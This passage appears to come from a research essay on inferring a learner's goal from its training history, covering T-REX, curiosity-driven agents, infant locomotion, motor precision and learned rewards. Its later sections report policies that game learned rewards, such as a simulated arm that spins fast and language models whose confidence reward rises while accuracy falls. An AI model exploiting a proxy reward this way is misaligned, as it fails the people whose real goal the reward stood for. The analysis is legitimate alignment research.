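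The same bias helps when progress toward the goal builds up visibly, as with broken bricks or red blocks in a bin, and many Atari games work like this. So the rule probably made the Atari results better than a ranking alone would have, but it can't explain all of them. Training on short clips failed completely on Enduro, so Brown and colleagues trained that reward on thinned-out versions of whole trajectories, and the policy still beat the best demonstration. The simulated-robot experiments, including those that ranked trajectories by time, used random clips without the rule. D-REX used the rule for Atari, with the less noisy clip starting no earlier than the noisier one.

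### Agents with no score to chase

If survival and coverage are generic, they should also improve in learners that have no external goal. Burda and colleagues tested something close to this in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. Their agents received no game score and no signal that an episode had ended. The only reward was for surprise:

$$r_t = \lVert f(x_t, a_t) - \phi(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

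Here φ(x) is a compressed description of the screen x, and f is a network that learns to predict the next description from the current screen and action. A large error means the agent has reached something it can't yet predict. As f improves, familiar places stop being rewarding and the agent has to go elsewhere.

These agents often played well. They outscored random play in 75 per cent of the Atari games when they used descriptions from a network that had learned by guessing which action connected two screens, and in 70 per cent when they used descriptions from an untrained network with random weights. An agent no better than random play would come out ahead in about half. In Super Mario Bros., an agent that practised in 2,048 copies of the game at once discovered 11 levels. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, the rallies grew so long that they broke the game emulator.

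The agents also learned to avoid dying, although nothing penalised death. Burda and colleagues explain that death sends the agent back to the start of the game, which it has seen many times and can predict well. An agent looking for new states therefore has a reason to survive, and surviving lets it reach more of them.

A curious agent's Breakout score rises over its history, and its later games have more broken bricks. T-REX would probably learn from this history to reward broken bricks, and an observer would wrongly conclude that the agent was trying to score points. The observer would be misled even though broken bricks look like a highly goal-specific feature. Nobody appears to have run this experiment, so the prediction is a conjecture.

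Curious agents are imperfect evidence for the thesis, though, because they are rewarded for very nearly the same thing as seeking out unfamiliar states. Their coverage is therefore closer to a goal than to a by-product. The study shows that rising coverage and survival don't necessarily indicate a goal such as a high score, but it leaves open how much they rise in a learner that has such a goal.

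The good scores also depend partly on the games. Burda and colleagues suggest that progress keeps bringing something new because designers lay games out that way. On a few titles, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents did worse than random play. Later work has mostly compared ways of measuring novelty. For example, *Dynamic Memory-based Curiosity* (2022) tried a new method on six Atari games without any game score, and reports that it beat one older method on all six and each of two others on four.

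An agent's coverage also depends on what counts as a new state. Burda and colleagues put a television in a maze of nine rooms and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Each picture was hard to predict, and the agent learned to reach the goal room much more slowly. If every different screen counted as a new state, such an agent could reach a huge number of states without leaving one room.

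### Rats in a maze

In the classic animal experiment, *Introduction and Removal of Reward, and Maze Performance in Rats* (1930), the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran hungry rats through a maze with 14 choice points once a day. One group always found food at the end, a second never did, and a third found it only from the eleventh day. Without food, the rats' errors fell slowly. Once the third group had found food, its errors dropped almost at once to about the level of the group that had always found it. Tolman called this latent learning, because the rats had learned the layout while wandering but had no reason to show it until they found food.

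This supports one half of the thesis and counts against the other. The rats did acquire generic knowledge, which would have helped them reach food anywhere in the maze. But it hardly showed in their behaviour, which is all an observer can learn from. The largest change in the third group's history came when the rats began to use that knowledge to get to the food. Errors in this maze were turns into blind alleys, so the improved rats also visited *fewer* places on each run. An observer who compared their early and late runs would see them cover less of the maze and keep to a route that led to the food.

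### Infants who walk to nowhere in particular

Infants learning to walk are closer to the learner that the thesis describes, because their skill visibly grows and they often walk with no obvious destination. *How Do You Learn to Walk?* (Adolph, Cole and colleagues, 2012) reports that infants aged 12 to 19 months averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour during free play. After they began to walk, infants took more steps, travelled farther and fell less. If we treat a fall as the end of an attempt, both survival and distance improved with practice.

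*It's the Journey, Not the Destination* (Hoch, O'Grady and Adolph, 2018) tested whether infants need somewhere to go in order to walk. The study compared 15-month-olds in a room full of toys, such as a stroller and a ball, with others in a room without toys. The two groups walked the same amount, so space to move was enough to get them walking. But infants with toys explored more of the room and covered more ground as the session went on, while infants without toys took fewer and fewer steps at a time and kept going back over the same floor.

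Experience doesn't increase movement in every setting. Hoch, Hospodar and colleagues (2024), in *Variations in Infants' Physical and Social Environments Shape Spontaneous Locomotion*, watched forty infants aged 12 to 22 months play for about eight minutes in each of four conditions. More experienced walkers moved more when the toys were things to push, carry or chase, but not when they were toys for the hands, such as a xylophone and a shape sorter. An observer who saw only sessions with hand toys could miss most of the improvement in walking.

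Researchers also disagree about how aimless infants are. *Changes in Posture and Interactive Behaviors as Infants Progress* followed infants from sitting to walking and found that they directed more of their behaviour at targets as they became mobile. It contrasts this with earlier work in which infants usually stopped walking in the middle of the floor and came across toys on the way. Both could be true, since an infant who covers more ground will meet more toys. But then contact with toys, a goal-directed feature, grows along with the ground covered, a generic one, and the observer has the same difficulty as with the curious agent in Breakout.

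The best evidence that wandering builds a generic skill comes from simulated robots. *Variety Wins* (Ossmy, Hoch and colleagues, 2018) joined the walking paths of 15 infants at play into an hour-long training course for simulated soccer robots. Other teams trained on straight lines, circles or squares. All the teams had the same kicking and teamwork skills, and each pair of teams played 1,000 matches. The team trained on infants' paths consistently beat the others, even though the infants had not been practising for soccer. In a second tournament, the team trained on the most varied mix of infant paths won.

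Ossmy and colleagues also note that infants' steps become more consistent with experience, while their paths remain as varied as before. Living learners therefore show the same pattern as the rail, where each movement becomes less random but the movements still lead to equally varied places. However, the robots were rewarded for reaching a series of destinations without falling, so the experiment shows that varied practice is useful for another goal. It does not show that an infant's own improvement consists mostly of such skill.

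## Why does control become more precise, and can precision reveal the goal?

Infants' steps become more consistent with practice, and the block robot's grip becomes steadier. Both are gains in *control precision*, which covers error, variability and smoothness. *Error* is how far a movement ends from its target. *Trial-to-trial variability* is how much repeated attempts at the same movement differ. A gripper that always lands 3 cm to the left of the block has a large error but no variability. Researchers usually measure *smoothness* by jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, with less jerk meaning a smoother movement.

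Policy entropy describes the choice of action, not its execution. A robot that always sends the same command to its motors has zero policy entropy, but if the motors are noisy, its gripper may land in a different place each time. A robot that chooses at random between two red blocks and grips either one perfectly has higher entropy and better precision.

In people, motor noise grows with the strength of the motor command (Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf, 2021, *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics of the Human Sensorimotor System*). Fast movements need strong commands, so they tend to be less accurate. Anyone can therefore make fewer errors by slowing down, without becoming more skilled.

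### What practice changes

*How is a motor skill learned?* (Shmuelof, Krakauer and Mazzoni, 2012) defined skill as a shift in the whole trade-off between speed and accuracy, so that accuracy gained by slowing down would not count as skill. Participants turned the wrist to steer a cursor through a narrow semicircular channel. After three days of practice within a limited range of speeds, they were more accurate across the range of speeds tested. Their average path changed only slightly, and most of the improvement came from lower trial-to-trial variability and smoother movement.

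A follow-up, *The neural correlates of learned motor acuity* (Shmuelof, Yang and colleagues, 2014), trained 13 people for three days and tested them before and after at the same slow speed. Their average path showed no significant change, but they left the channel less often and their movements varied less. An observer who recorded only the average path would have missed the improvement.

Newer studies of other tasks find similar gains. Kasiri, Biffi and colleagues (2023), in *Improvement of speed-accuracy tradeoff during practice of a point-to-point task in children*, report that children with acquired dystonia, a movement disorder, improved their speed-accuracy trade-off with practice. In *Task-relevant haptic feedback improves asymptotic performance in de novo arm control acquisition*, people learned an unfamiliar way of controlling an arm, and their erratic paths became straighter.

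### Does precision serve other goals?

Suppose the block robot's gripper has to land within 1 cm of a block's centre to pick it up, and its landing error along one axis is Gaussian with a mean of zero. It succeeds 38 per cent of the time if the standard deviation is 2 cm, 68 per cent if it is 1 cm, and 95 per cent if it is 0.5 cm. The calculation is the same for red and blue blocks, so a robot with either goal benefits equally from a steadier arm.

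This assumes that a robot that becomes steadier with red blocks also becomes steadier with blue ones. Bashford, Kobak and colleagues (2020), in *Motor skill learning decreases motor variability and increases planning horizon*, found this kind of transfer when they asked people to keep a cursor inside a winding path that scrolled down a screen. Each path was new, so participants could not have memorised it. The 32 who practised for half an hour a day kept the cursor inside the path 66.9 per cent of the time on the first day and 79.6 per cent on the fifth.

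Bashford and colleagues then hid all but a short stretch of the path ahead. With only about 3 cm visible, trained people did hardly better than 30 untrained ones (42.5 against 41.4 per cent). With the whole path visible, trained people scored 82.8 per cent and untrained people 65.7. Trained people were less variable, but they also planned further ahead, and the researchers estimate that this planning accounts for a third to a half of the gain. Planning ahead is another generic skill, and an observer who measures only steadiness would miss it.

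The evidence against transfer comes from the wrist task. Gonda, Shkedy Rabani and colleagues (2019), in *Fast and specific*, tested people on four versions of it, one for each combination of hand and direction. Some people then trained on one version, making 270 movements a day for two or three days, while others only took the tests. Everyone improved on all four versions between the first test and the last. Training improved accuracy further, but only for the trained hand moving in the trained direction.

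Variability and jerk also fell between the tests, but training did not significantly reduce either any further. In a second experiment, about 15 minutes of exposure to a single version improved accuracy and reduced variability. So some precision comes quickly, and the precision gained later by repeating one movement may be quite specific to that movement. Bashford and colleagues' study may have found a different result because its participants practised on constantly changing paths.

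This specificity helps an observer only if the recorded features preserve it. Two people who practise opposite directions both improve, so an observer can't tell them apart using a single accuracy feature. Measuring accuracy separately for each direction could distinguish them, because each person would improve more in the direction they practised. Similarly, if the block robot's grip improves more on red blocks than on blue ones, that is evidence about its goal, but a general precision feature averages out the difference.

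### What skilled movers leave uncorrected

The best argument that precision reveals the goal concerns the errors that remain after practice. *Task‐dependent responses to muscle vibration during reaching* compares movement with steering a boat, where a gust of wind needs a stronger correction in a narrow channel than on the open sea. Todorov and Jordan argue in *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement* that an optimal controller corrects a deviation only if it interferes with the task. Correcting a harmless deviation takes effort, and because noise grows with the motor command, it can also make the movement less accurate.

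They derive this for a broad class of control problems. Let v(x) be the lowest expected cost from state x until the end of the task. The optimal command is then

$$u^*(x) = -Z^{-1}B^{\top}\nabla v(x)$$

Here B describes how commands move the body, and Z is larger when effort is costly or when commands add a lot of noise. The command pushes the body in the direction that lowers the future cost. If a deviation leaves the body where v has no slope, the controller does not correct it. Noise therefore accumulates in directions that don't matter to the task, while corrections keep it small in the others.

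### A two-joint arm

A robot arm might have two segments of equal length, like a desk lamp. The first rises from the base at 45 degrees, and the second descends at 45 degrees to the fingertip. One motor sets each segment's angle to the horizontal. If the two angles are off by small amounts a and b, the fingertip's height changes in proportion to a + b, and its reach, or distance from the base, changes in proportion to b − a.

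In an invented example, one learner has to touch any point on a horizontal line. If the first segment of its arm is a degree too high and the second a degree too low, its fingertip moves along the line and stays on target. A second learner has the same arm but has to touch a vertical line, so only its reach matters. Both start with independent errors and halve their total variance through practice.

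| Variance or covariance (square degrees) | Both learners, early | Horizontal line, late | Vertical line, late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of a | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Variance of b | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Total joint variance | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Covariance of a and b | 0 | −1.8 | +1.8 |
| Variance of a + b (height) | 8 | 0.4 | 7.6 |
| Variance of b − a (reach) | 8 | 7.6 | 0.4 |

The first learner's height varies a twentieth as much as before, while its reach varies almost as much as it did. The second learner shows the reverse. Yet an observer who measures each joint separately sees the same improvement in both learners. Averaged over the two learners, late variance is 4 in both height and reach, half its early value. This halving is the generic part of the improvement, and the goal determines how each learner departs from that average.

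Todorov and Jordan's simulations show the same contrast without assuming it in advance. Todorov and Jordan computed near-optimal control for two points that move along a line. When the task was to stop at the same place, the points always stopped close together, but the place varied. When the task was to put their midpoint at zero, the leftover variance shifted to the distance between them, which no longer mattered. In 100 randomly generated control problems, variance also tended to be smaller in directions where errors were penalized more.

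### Why average features miss the pattern

A reward that is a weighted sum of a and b can't detect the improvement or the goal. In the example, both errors average zero at both stages, so the ranking loss gives them no weight. Adding a² and b² as features lets the observer detect the improvement, but not the goal, because both averages fall from 4 to 2 for either learner. Only the average of the product ab differs between the learners, falling to −1.8 for the first and rising to 1.8 for the second.

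The earlier formula for the ranking loss's weights assumed that the within-stage covariance stays the same, but here it is the only thing that changes. If the observer includes a², b² and ab as features, and the errors are Gaussian with an average of zero, the ranking loss is lowest for the score

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,x^{\top}\left(\Sigma_{\text{early}}^{-1} - \Sigma_{\text{late}}^{-1}\right)x, \qquad x = (a, b)$$

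where the two matrices are the covariances of a and b at each stage. For the first learner, this score penalises a squared error in height 361 times as heavily as an equal squared error in reach. A reward learned only from the order of the attempts would therefore capture the goal almost perfectly.

T-REX's neural network could learn to compute the product ab if each state includes both angles and, when the line moves between attempts, the line's position.

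### Fitting a goal to variability

Schultheis and colleagues infer a goal from variability more directly, using a form of *inverse optimal control*. They first guess the penalties for effort and for missing the task's requirements. They then compute nearly optimal control under those penalties, accounting for noise in the person's movements and senses, and predict a distribution of trajectories. Finally, they adjust the penalties until the observed trajectories are as probable as possible. Because the method fits the whole distribution, it can use the spread of the movements as well as their average.

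They tested it on simulated reaching movements with three unknown costs, for effort, final hand speed and final hand acceleration. From 100 trajectories, it recovered the costs with a typical error of 0.027 on a logarithmic scale. The error was 1.766 when they left out the noise that grows with the command, and 0.702 when they replaced that noise with constant noise of the right average size. The method therefore needs a good model of how noise arises as well as how much there is.

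Costs fitted to recordings of a monkey's reaching movements produced simulated movements that looked much like the real ones. This is weaker evidence, because nobody knows the monkey's true costs and different costs might produce similar movements.

In the reaching tests, Schultheis and colleagues also supplied the target, which an observer of an unknown learner may not know, and inferred only how the mover traded off effort against the way the movement ended. They assumed linear dynamics, quadratic costs and an agent that already acts optimally given its noise, so the method suits a skilled mover better than a beginner. *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty* (2023) extends the approach to non-linear systems and separates uncertain perception from the costs of behaviour. That distinction matters because a person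 may fail to correct an error they can't see, even if they care about it.

### Does the pattern survive practice?

The minimal intervention principle predicts that movements vary more where the task imposes no constraint. Osu, Morishige and colleagues (2015), in *Practice reduces task relevant variance modulation and forms nominal trajectory*, found that this pattern faded with practice, though it should persist if the principle describes skilled people. Their participants moved a hand through a series of targets until they had made 50 successful movements. Early on, paths varied more between the targets, where the task imposed no constraint, than at them. This difference shrank with practice in all six tasks, significantly in five. Variability did not change significantly at the targets, but it fell at some points between them.

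Osu and colleagues found that variability over time followed the hand's speed more closely than the targets. In two tasks, variability was lowest where the hand moved slowest rather than at the targets. They conclude that people settle on a preferred path and increasingly follow it. They acknowledge, however, that optimal feedback control could explain the change if practice makes people put more weight on saving effort.

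This is a serious problem for an observer who ranks attempts by time. If the features are squared deviations from the usual path, the ranking loss would penalise deviations between the targets, where variance fell, but give almost no weight to deviations at the targets, where variance hardly changed. The learned reward would then favour keeping to the habitual path between the targets over hitting the targets themselves. This prediction applies the formula for the two-joint arm to Osu and colleagues' result, and nobody appears to have tested it.

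Other experiments find exceptions to the principle. *Speeded Reaching Movements around Invisible Obstacles* found no evidence that people shifted their variability into the direction where it would do less harm. *Spatio-temporal analysis reveals active control of both task-relevant and task-irrelevant variables* (Rácz and Valero-Cuevas, 2013) found that people holding an object still with three fingers also controlled variables that didn't affect the task. *Stochastic optimal open-loop control as a theory of force and impedance planning* reproduces the expected pattern without feedback corrections, using a model that stiffens the arm by tensing opposing muscles. The goal still shapes the pattern in that model, but a method that assumes sensory feedback would lead to the wrong explanation of how it arose.

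Learners with very different goals can all become smoother and less variable overall, so these gains are the generic part of precision. Evidence of intent comes from *which* deviations a learner reduces or corrects. An observer who can intervene could test this by nudging the desk-lamp arm along the line, then away from it, and comparing the corrections. An observer who only has recordings should examine the variability at each stage separately, because early attempts may show what matters to the learner more clearly than practised ones.

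## What happens when a policy is trained beyond the best trajectory?

T-REX's last step trains a new policy on the learned reward. Before this step, the reward is only used to rank trajectories that the learner produced. The new policy can produce trajectories unlike any in the history, and reinforcement learning moves it towards whatever the reward scores highest.

At the Gaussian optimum, the block robot's learned weights were 60 for decisiveness, 50 for coverage, 60 for precision and 5 for the fraction of red blocks binned. Suppose its late attempts average 0.8 for decisiveness and 0.3 for red blocks, and a new policy raises decisiveness by 0.2 but bins no red blocks. The policy gains 60 × 0.2 = 12 points and loses 5 × 0.3 = 1.5, so its learned score rises by 10.5 even though it has failed completely by the robot's own standard.

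The observer can't see this in the history. Decisiveness and red blocks increased together from the early attempts to the late ones, so a reward based mostly on decisiveness still ranks the attempts almost correctly. The gain of 10.5 isn't suspicious either, because the learned scores of late attempts already have a standard deviation of about 10.

The weight on red blocks is positive, so the new policy will still bin them when doing so doesn't lower its score elsewhere. But one more block adds only 0.5 points, as much as a rise of 0.008 in decisiveness or precision. If picking up a block loses more than 0.5 points elsewhere, the policy scores higher by leaving it on the table. The harm therefore depends on how often generic skill and the goal conflict.

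### When skill and goal start to conflict

The earlier model of small learning steps suggests that they don't conflict at first. In that model, the learner's features change by Δ = αGω, where ω is the learner's own reward weights and G records how far features depend on the same parameters. A new policy that follows the gradient of the learned reward changes its features in the direction Gw. With w = Σ⁻¹Δ, the learner's true return then changes in proportion to

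$$\omega^{\top}Gw = \omega^{\top}G\,\Sigma^{-1}\Delta = \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\Delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\Delta$$

This is positive whenever the history shows any change. So if the new policy starts where the learner stopped, and G is still the same, a small step on the learned reward also improves the learner's true return, even if nearly all the weight is on generic skill. This follows from the simplified model, and it counts against any claim that training on such a reward must do harm immediately.

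The goal still loses ground relative to skill. In the example of the arm with two parameters, the learner's own step raised precision by 3 and the red-block count by 2. After one step of the ranking loss, the learned weights are in the same proportion, 3 to 2. A policy that takes one step on this reward changes by

$$\begin{pmatrix} 9 & 3 \\ 3 & 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 33 \\ 13 \end{pmatrix}$$

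Precision now rises 2.5 times as much as the red-block count, compared with 1.5 times in the learner's history. The learner's goal has passed through G twice, once when the learner improved and once when the new policy trained, and each pass favours the features that are easiest to change.

Real harm begins when G changes. A clumsy arm drops blocks, so steadiness helps it to bin them. Once the arm hardly ever drops anything, the easiest way to become steadier still may be to stop lifting blocks, because a load makes it shake. Suppose one more unit of steadiness still adds 3 to precision but now *lowers* the red-block count by 1. The same learned weights then give

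$$\begin{pmatrix} 9 & -3 \\ -3 & 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 21 \\ -5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The new policy becomes more precise and bins fewer red blocks, and its learned score keeps rising. At the same point, the original learner training on its own reward would change by (−3, 2), giving up some precision to bin more blocks.

Real learners may reach such a turning point, but this is a conjecture. It seems likely for skills with a ceiling, since the easy improvements that help with everything run out first. The observer can't see the turning point in the history if the learner hadn't reached it by the last trajectory.

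### A condition for beating the demonstrator

Errors in the learned reward also grow because features can take more extreme values outside the history. Suppose the learned reward adds 0.01 points per unit of joint speed, although the learner's true reward doesn't depend on speed. If speeds in the history stay below 5, the error is at most 0.05 points per step and will rarely change a ranking. A policy that reaches a speed of 500 gets 5 extra points per step from the same error.

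The theory behind D-REX includes a condition under which such errors are small enough. Brown and colleagues assume that the learned reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. They prove that the new policy beats the demonstrator if

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\mathcal{D}) > \epsilon_{\Phi} + \frac{2\lVert\epsilon\rVert_{\infty}}{1-\gamma}$$

Here J is the expected discounted return under the demonstrator's true reward. The left-hand side is the gap in return between the best possible policy, π\*, and the demonstrations, 𝒟, so a poor demonstrator is easier to beat. Because J(𝒟) is the *average* return of the demonstrations, a policy can beat the demonstrator in this sense and still score below the best demonstration.

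ε_Φ measures how much the new policy's behaviour differs from the best policy's. Each feature is summed over a run, with later steps counting for less, and ε_Φ is the largest difference between the two policies' sums for any one feature. If the new policy spins an arm that the best policy holds still, ε_Φ is large. The proof doesn't use the fact that the new policy was trained on the learned reward, and a short calculation shows that ε_Φ is unnecessary if the new policy is exactly optimal for that reward.

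The last term contains ‖ε‖∞, the largest error of the learned reward in any state. Dividing by 1 − γ adds this error up over a whole run, so with γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 per step becomes 1. The factor of 2 is needed because the learned reward may be too low for the best policy and too high for the new one.

The condition is hard to satisfy because "in any state" includes states that never appear in the history. An observer can rank every recorded trajectory correctly without knowing how large ‖ε‖∞ is.

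The condition fails for the block robot, assuming that each attempt is a single step, so that γ = 0, and that any combination of feature values between 0 and 1 is possible. Scaled to sum to 1, the learned weights are 0.34, 0.29, 0.34 and 0.03, while the true ones are 0, 0, 0 and 1. An attempt with perfect generic skill and no red blocks has a learned reward of 0.97 and a true reward of zero. The right-hand side is therefore at least 1.94, but no demonstrator can fall short of the best policy by more than 1. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the new policy might still beat the robot, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

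### High accuracy, poor policies

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) used three simulated robot tasks to test what happens when a policy trains on a reward that ranks trajectories well. In Reacher, an arm with two joints has to bring its fingertip to a target. The other two tasks are feeding a person with a spoon and scratching an itch on a person's arm.

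For each task, they generated 324 trajectories and labelled the better one in each of the 52,326 possible pairs. They trained a small neural network on these labels with the same kind of loss as T-REX. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, each for a million steps, and repeated this with three random seeds.

| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward | Learned score of first policy | Learned score of second policy |
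|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

The last two columns show that the learned reward gave the bad policy a *higher* score than the good one on every task, so the cause was not a failure of reinforcement learning to optimise the reward. Tien and colleagues use the term *reward misidentification* for cases like this, where the learned reward is accurate on held-out data but leads to poor behaviour when a policy trains on it.

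The Reacher policy folded its arm and spun very fast. The true reward depends only on the fingertip's distance from the target and how much torque the joints use, not on joint speed. But in the training data, states with high reward were slightly more likely to have high joint speeds, so the network learned to score higher speeds slightly higher. This hardly mattered among the recorded trajectories. The network scored a folded arm below a successful reach when the folded arm wasn't spinning fast. Once the policy could choose its own speed, it reached speeds far outside the data, and the small bonus for speed outweighed everything else in the score. The learned reward had other errors, such as giving higher scores to larger distances from the target along one axis.

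In the feeding task, the error involved a feature that does matter, the spoon's position. Most recorded trajectories approached the mouth from the front, so the network could reward moving the spoon in one direction rather than bringing it closer to the mouth. The policy learned to carry the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

More data helped on only some tasks. Success on the feeding task rose from 5.7 per cent with 780 pairs to 60.3 per cent with 52,326. In Reacher, test accuracy rose from 93.9 to 96.6 per cent over the same range and success rose slightly, but the policy's true return fell from −13 to −43.

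Tien and colleagues also measured how the error grows outside the training data. They used EPIC, a distance between reward functions that ignores differences with no effect on which policy is best. For one network, the learned reward's distance from the true reward was 0.23 on the states used for reward learning and 0.60 on the states that the new policy visited. A larger network was slightly more accurate on the first set of states, with a distance of 0.21, but less accurate on the second, with a distance of 0.71.

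This is strong evidence that optimisation amplifies small errors, but only indirect evidence for the thesis. Tien and colleagues made their trajectories by replacing between 0 and 100 per cent of an expert policy's actions with random ones, and they used the true reward to decide which trajectory in each pair was better. The new policies amplified a correlate of the goal, which need not be a generic skill. Spinning an arm at high speed or moving a spoon behind someone's head, for example, would help with very few goals.

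For Reacher, the experiments also used trajectories from saved checkpoints of a learning agent, which are closer to a learner's history. The policies did about as well as those from noisy trajectories, or worse. The labels still came from the true reward, so an observer who ranked trajectories by time would have less information about the goal. That observer would probably do no better, but the experiments didn't test this.

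HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, was an exception, as the learned reward roughly agreed with the true one when the network was given at least 7,140 pairs. Tien and colleagues explain that the true reward for this task depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network receives as an input. In the terms of the block robot example, forward speed was a goal-specific feature that was easy to extract and changed a great deal, so it got most of the weight.

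### Rewarding confidence alone

More recent experiments with language models come closer to amplifying a generic skill by rewarding a model for being confident in its answers, whether or not they are right. In effect, this puts all the weight on decisiveness and none on the goal, which is a more extreme weighting than an observer would be likely to learn from a learner's history.

Zhang and colleagues, in *No Free Lunch*, trained several small models in this way on 7,500 mathematics problems. One of their rewards, self-certainty, measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token are from uniform, averaged over the response. These are the percentages of correct answers on the MATH500 benchmark during training:

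| Model | Step 0 | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 | Step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4 | 58.3 | 52.6 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.7 | 62.1 | 57.1 | 56.3 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 51.8 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6 | 62.1 | 59.1 | 53.4 | 49.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.2 | 63.0 | 64.6 | 65.6 | 67.0 |

Two models improved briefly and then fell below their starting point, and two got worse from the start. The last model, which had already trained on a large amount of mathematics, kept improving.

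The pattern also depended on the test. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded low entropy per token instead, Qwen3-4B's score on MATH500 rose from 59.1 to 78.8 per cent over 80 steps. Its score on the much harder AIME 2025 rose from 50.0 to 61.5 per cent by step 20, then fell to 30.8 per cent.

Much of the early gain came from better formatting rather than better mathematics. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B reached the right answer on 291 MATH500 problems, but 31 of those answers were in the wrong format and earned no credit. After 20 steps, it had 289 right answers and only one was in the wrong format, so its score rose. After 40 steps, the format was still fine, but the number of right answers had dropped to 261.

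Zhang and colleagues describe this as a move from too little confidence to too much. In their example, Qwen3-1.7B has to find the remainder of a long polynomial division. The untrained model finds the correct remainder, −13x + 3, but keeps rechecking it until it runs out of space. After 40 steps of training, the model solves the problem and stops. After 80 steps, it adds the terms incorrectly and gives −5x + 3 without checking.

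The Boltzmann model can produce the same rise and fall. When its action values were accurate, raising β always improved the average result. Suppose instead that the block robot correctly values reaching for a red block at 1 and reaching for a blue one or waiting at 0, but values pushing the pile at 1.1 when it is worth 0. Its chance of reaching for red is then 25 per cent at β = 0, 41 per cent at β = 3, 38 per cent at β = 5 and 12 per cent at β = 20.

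At first, making the robot more decisive (raising β) shifts probability away from the two options it correctly estimates to be worthless. Raising β further shifts probability from the red block to the pile. In general, the rate at which average true value changes with β equals the covariance between estimated and true values across the actions the robot chooses. Raising β therefore increases average true value while randomness is the main cause of failure, but reduces it once errors in the estimates become the main cause.

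*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about rewards based on a model's own confidence. One such reward gives a point for each answer that matches the model's most common answer to the same problem. The paper proves that training on this reward pushes the model towards always giving the answer that was most common at the start, provided that this answer remains the most common throughout. Whether the model becomes reliably right or reliably wrong on a problem therefore depends on whether that initial answer was correct.

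In the main experiment, training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on majority votes at first matched or beat training on the correct answers, but later the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Nearly every setting tested with five such rewards eventually failed in this way, and even the most stable lasted only about 1,000 steps.

In some of the failures, the policy raised a measure of confidence without gaining the skill that the measure was supposed to indicate. A reward equal to the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewards for low average entropy led to repetition, since a model can predict repeated text with near certainty.

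He et al. also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time. Training changed whether the model's preferred answer was right in only 3 cases, and strengthened the existing preference in the other 22. Yet training on problems where the model mostly reinforced wrong answers could still correct its answers to two other problems. This suggests that the added decisiveness was generic. It carried over to new problems, and helped there because the model's judgement on them was better.

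A reward learned from a history should do better than a reward for confidence alone, because it usually gives some weight to the goal. But these experiments cast doubt on the idea that more of a useful skill always helps. They also suggest that an observer could benefit from amplifying generic skill when the learner already knows what to do and fails mainly through randomness or clumsiness. In that case, a policy trained on generic skill alone could beat the learner at its own goal.

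### Extending the weights instead

There is another way to go beyond a learner's history, which involves no learned reward. An observer with access to the learner's weights can measure how they changed during training and continue the change in the same direction. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, a paper first titled *Not All Steps Are Informative*, tested this on language models that had trained on problems with checkable answers. From the weights W at two training steps, t₀ and t₁, they predicted the weights at a later step:

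$$W_{\text{later}} = W_{t_0} + \beta\,(W_{t_1} - W_{t_0}), \qquad \beta > 1$$

(This β is a distance, unrelated to the Boltzmann model.) The method works because most weights change almost linearly during this kind of training. When the weights were predicted from the first 300 steps, accuracy on AIME 2024 improved up to about predicted step 900 and then declined. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to small errors in the estimated direction, which grow with distance.

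Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, extended only the single largest direction of change in each weight matrix. Using 15 to 20 per cent of a 500-step training run, they matched the full run's accuracy on the MATH benchmark for two models (71.6 against 71.5 per cent, and 85.6 against 85.5) and came close for a third (87.4 against 88.5). Extending the line further was riskier. These are the results, in per cent, when they used only the first 50 steps:

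| Model | Before training | 500 real steps | Predicted step 500 | Predicted step 750 | Predicted step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2 | 71.5 | 70.8 | 70.8 | 66.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64.0 | 85.5 | 84.1 | 82.5 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 73.9 | 88.5 | 84.7 | 57.4 | 22.7 |

Wei and colleagues tried using a longer stretch of history, the first 125 steps. This helped the largest model, which still scored 85.6 per cent at step 1,000, but hurt the 4-billion-parameter model, which scored 50.9 per cent. Even at its best, the method hardly improved on the full training run. It improved well beyond the best checkpoint in the part of the run it used, but ordinary training would have achieved most of that improvement anyway.

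In contrast to the failures of learned rewards, these results show that a policy can follow the main direction of improvement a long way past the observed history before performance suffers. Extending the weights moves the policy along one fixed line. To a first approximation, skill and success at the task keep rising in the same proportion as before, because the parameters keep changing in the way that produced both in the history. Training on a learned reward instead searches all the policies it can reach, and will find one that raises skill at the expense of the goal if the reward favours it.

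The fixed line also contains information about the goal that a learned reward may lose. Wang and colleagues prove that, if the weights stay close to their starting point, training mostly follows the average gradient of the model's early successful responses, with success determined by the true reward. A reward trained on the learner's behaviour with a ranking loss can depend very little on success if success is rare or noisy, but the change in the model's weights still includes its effect.

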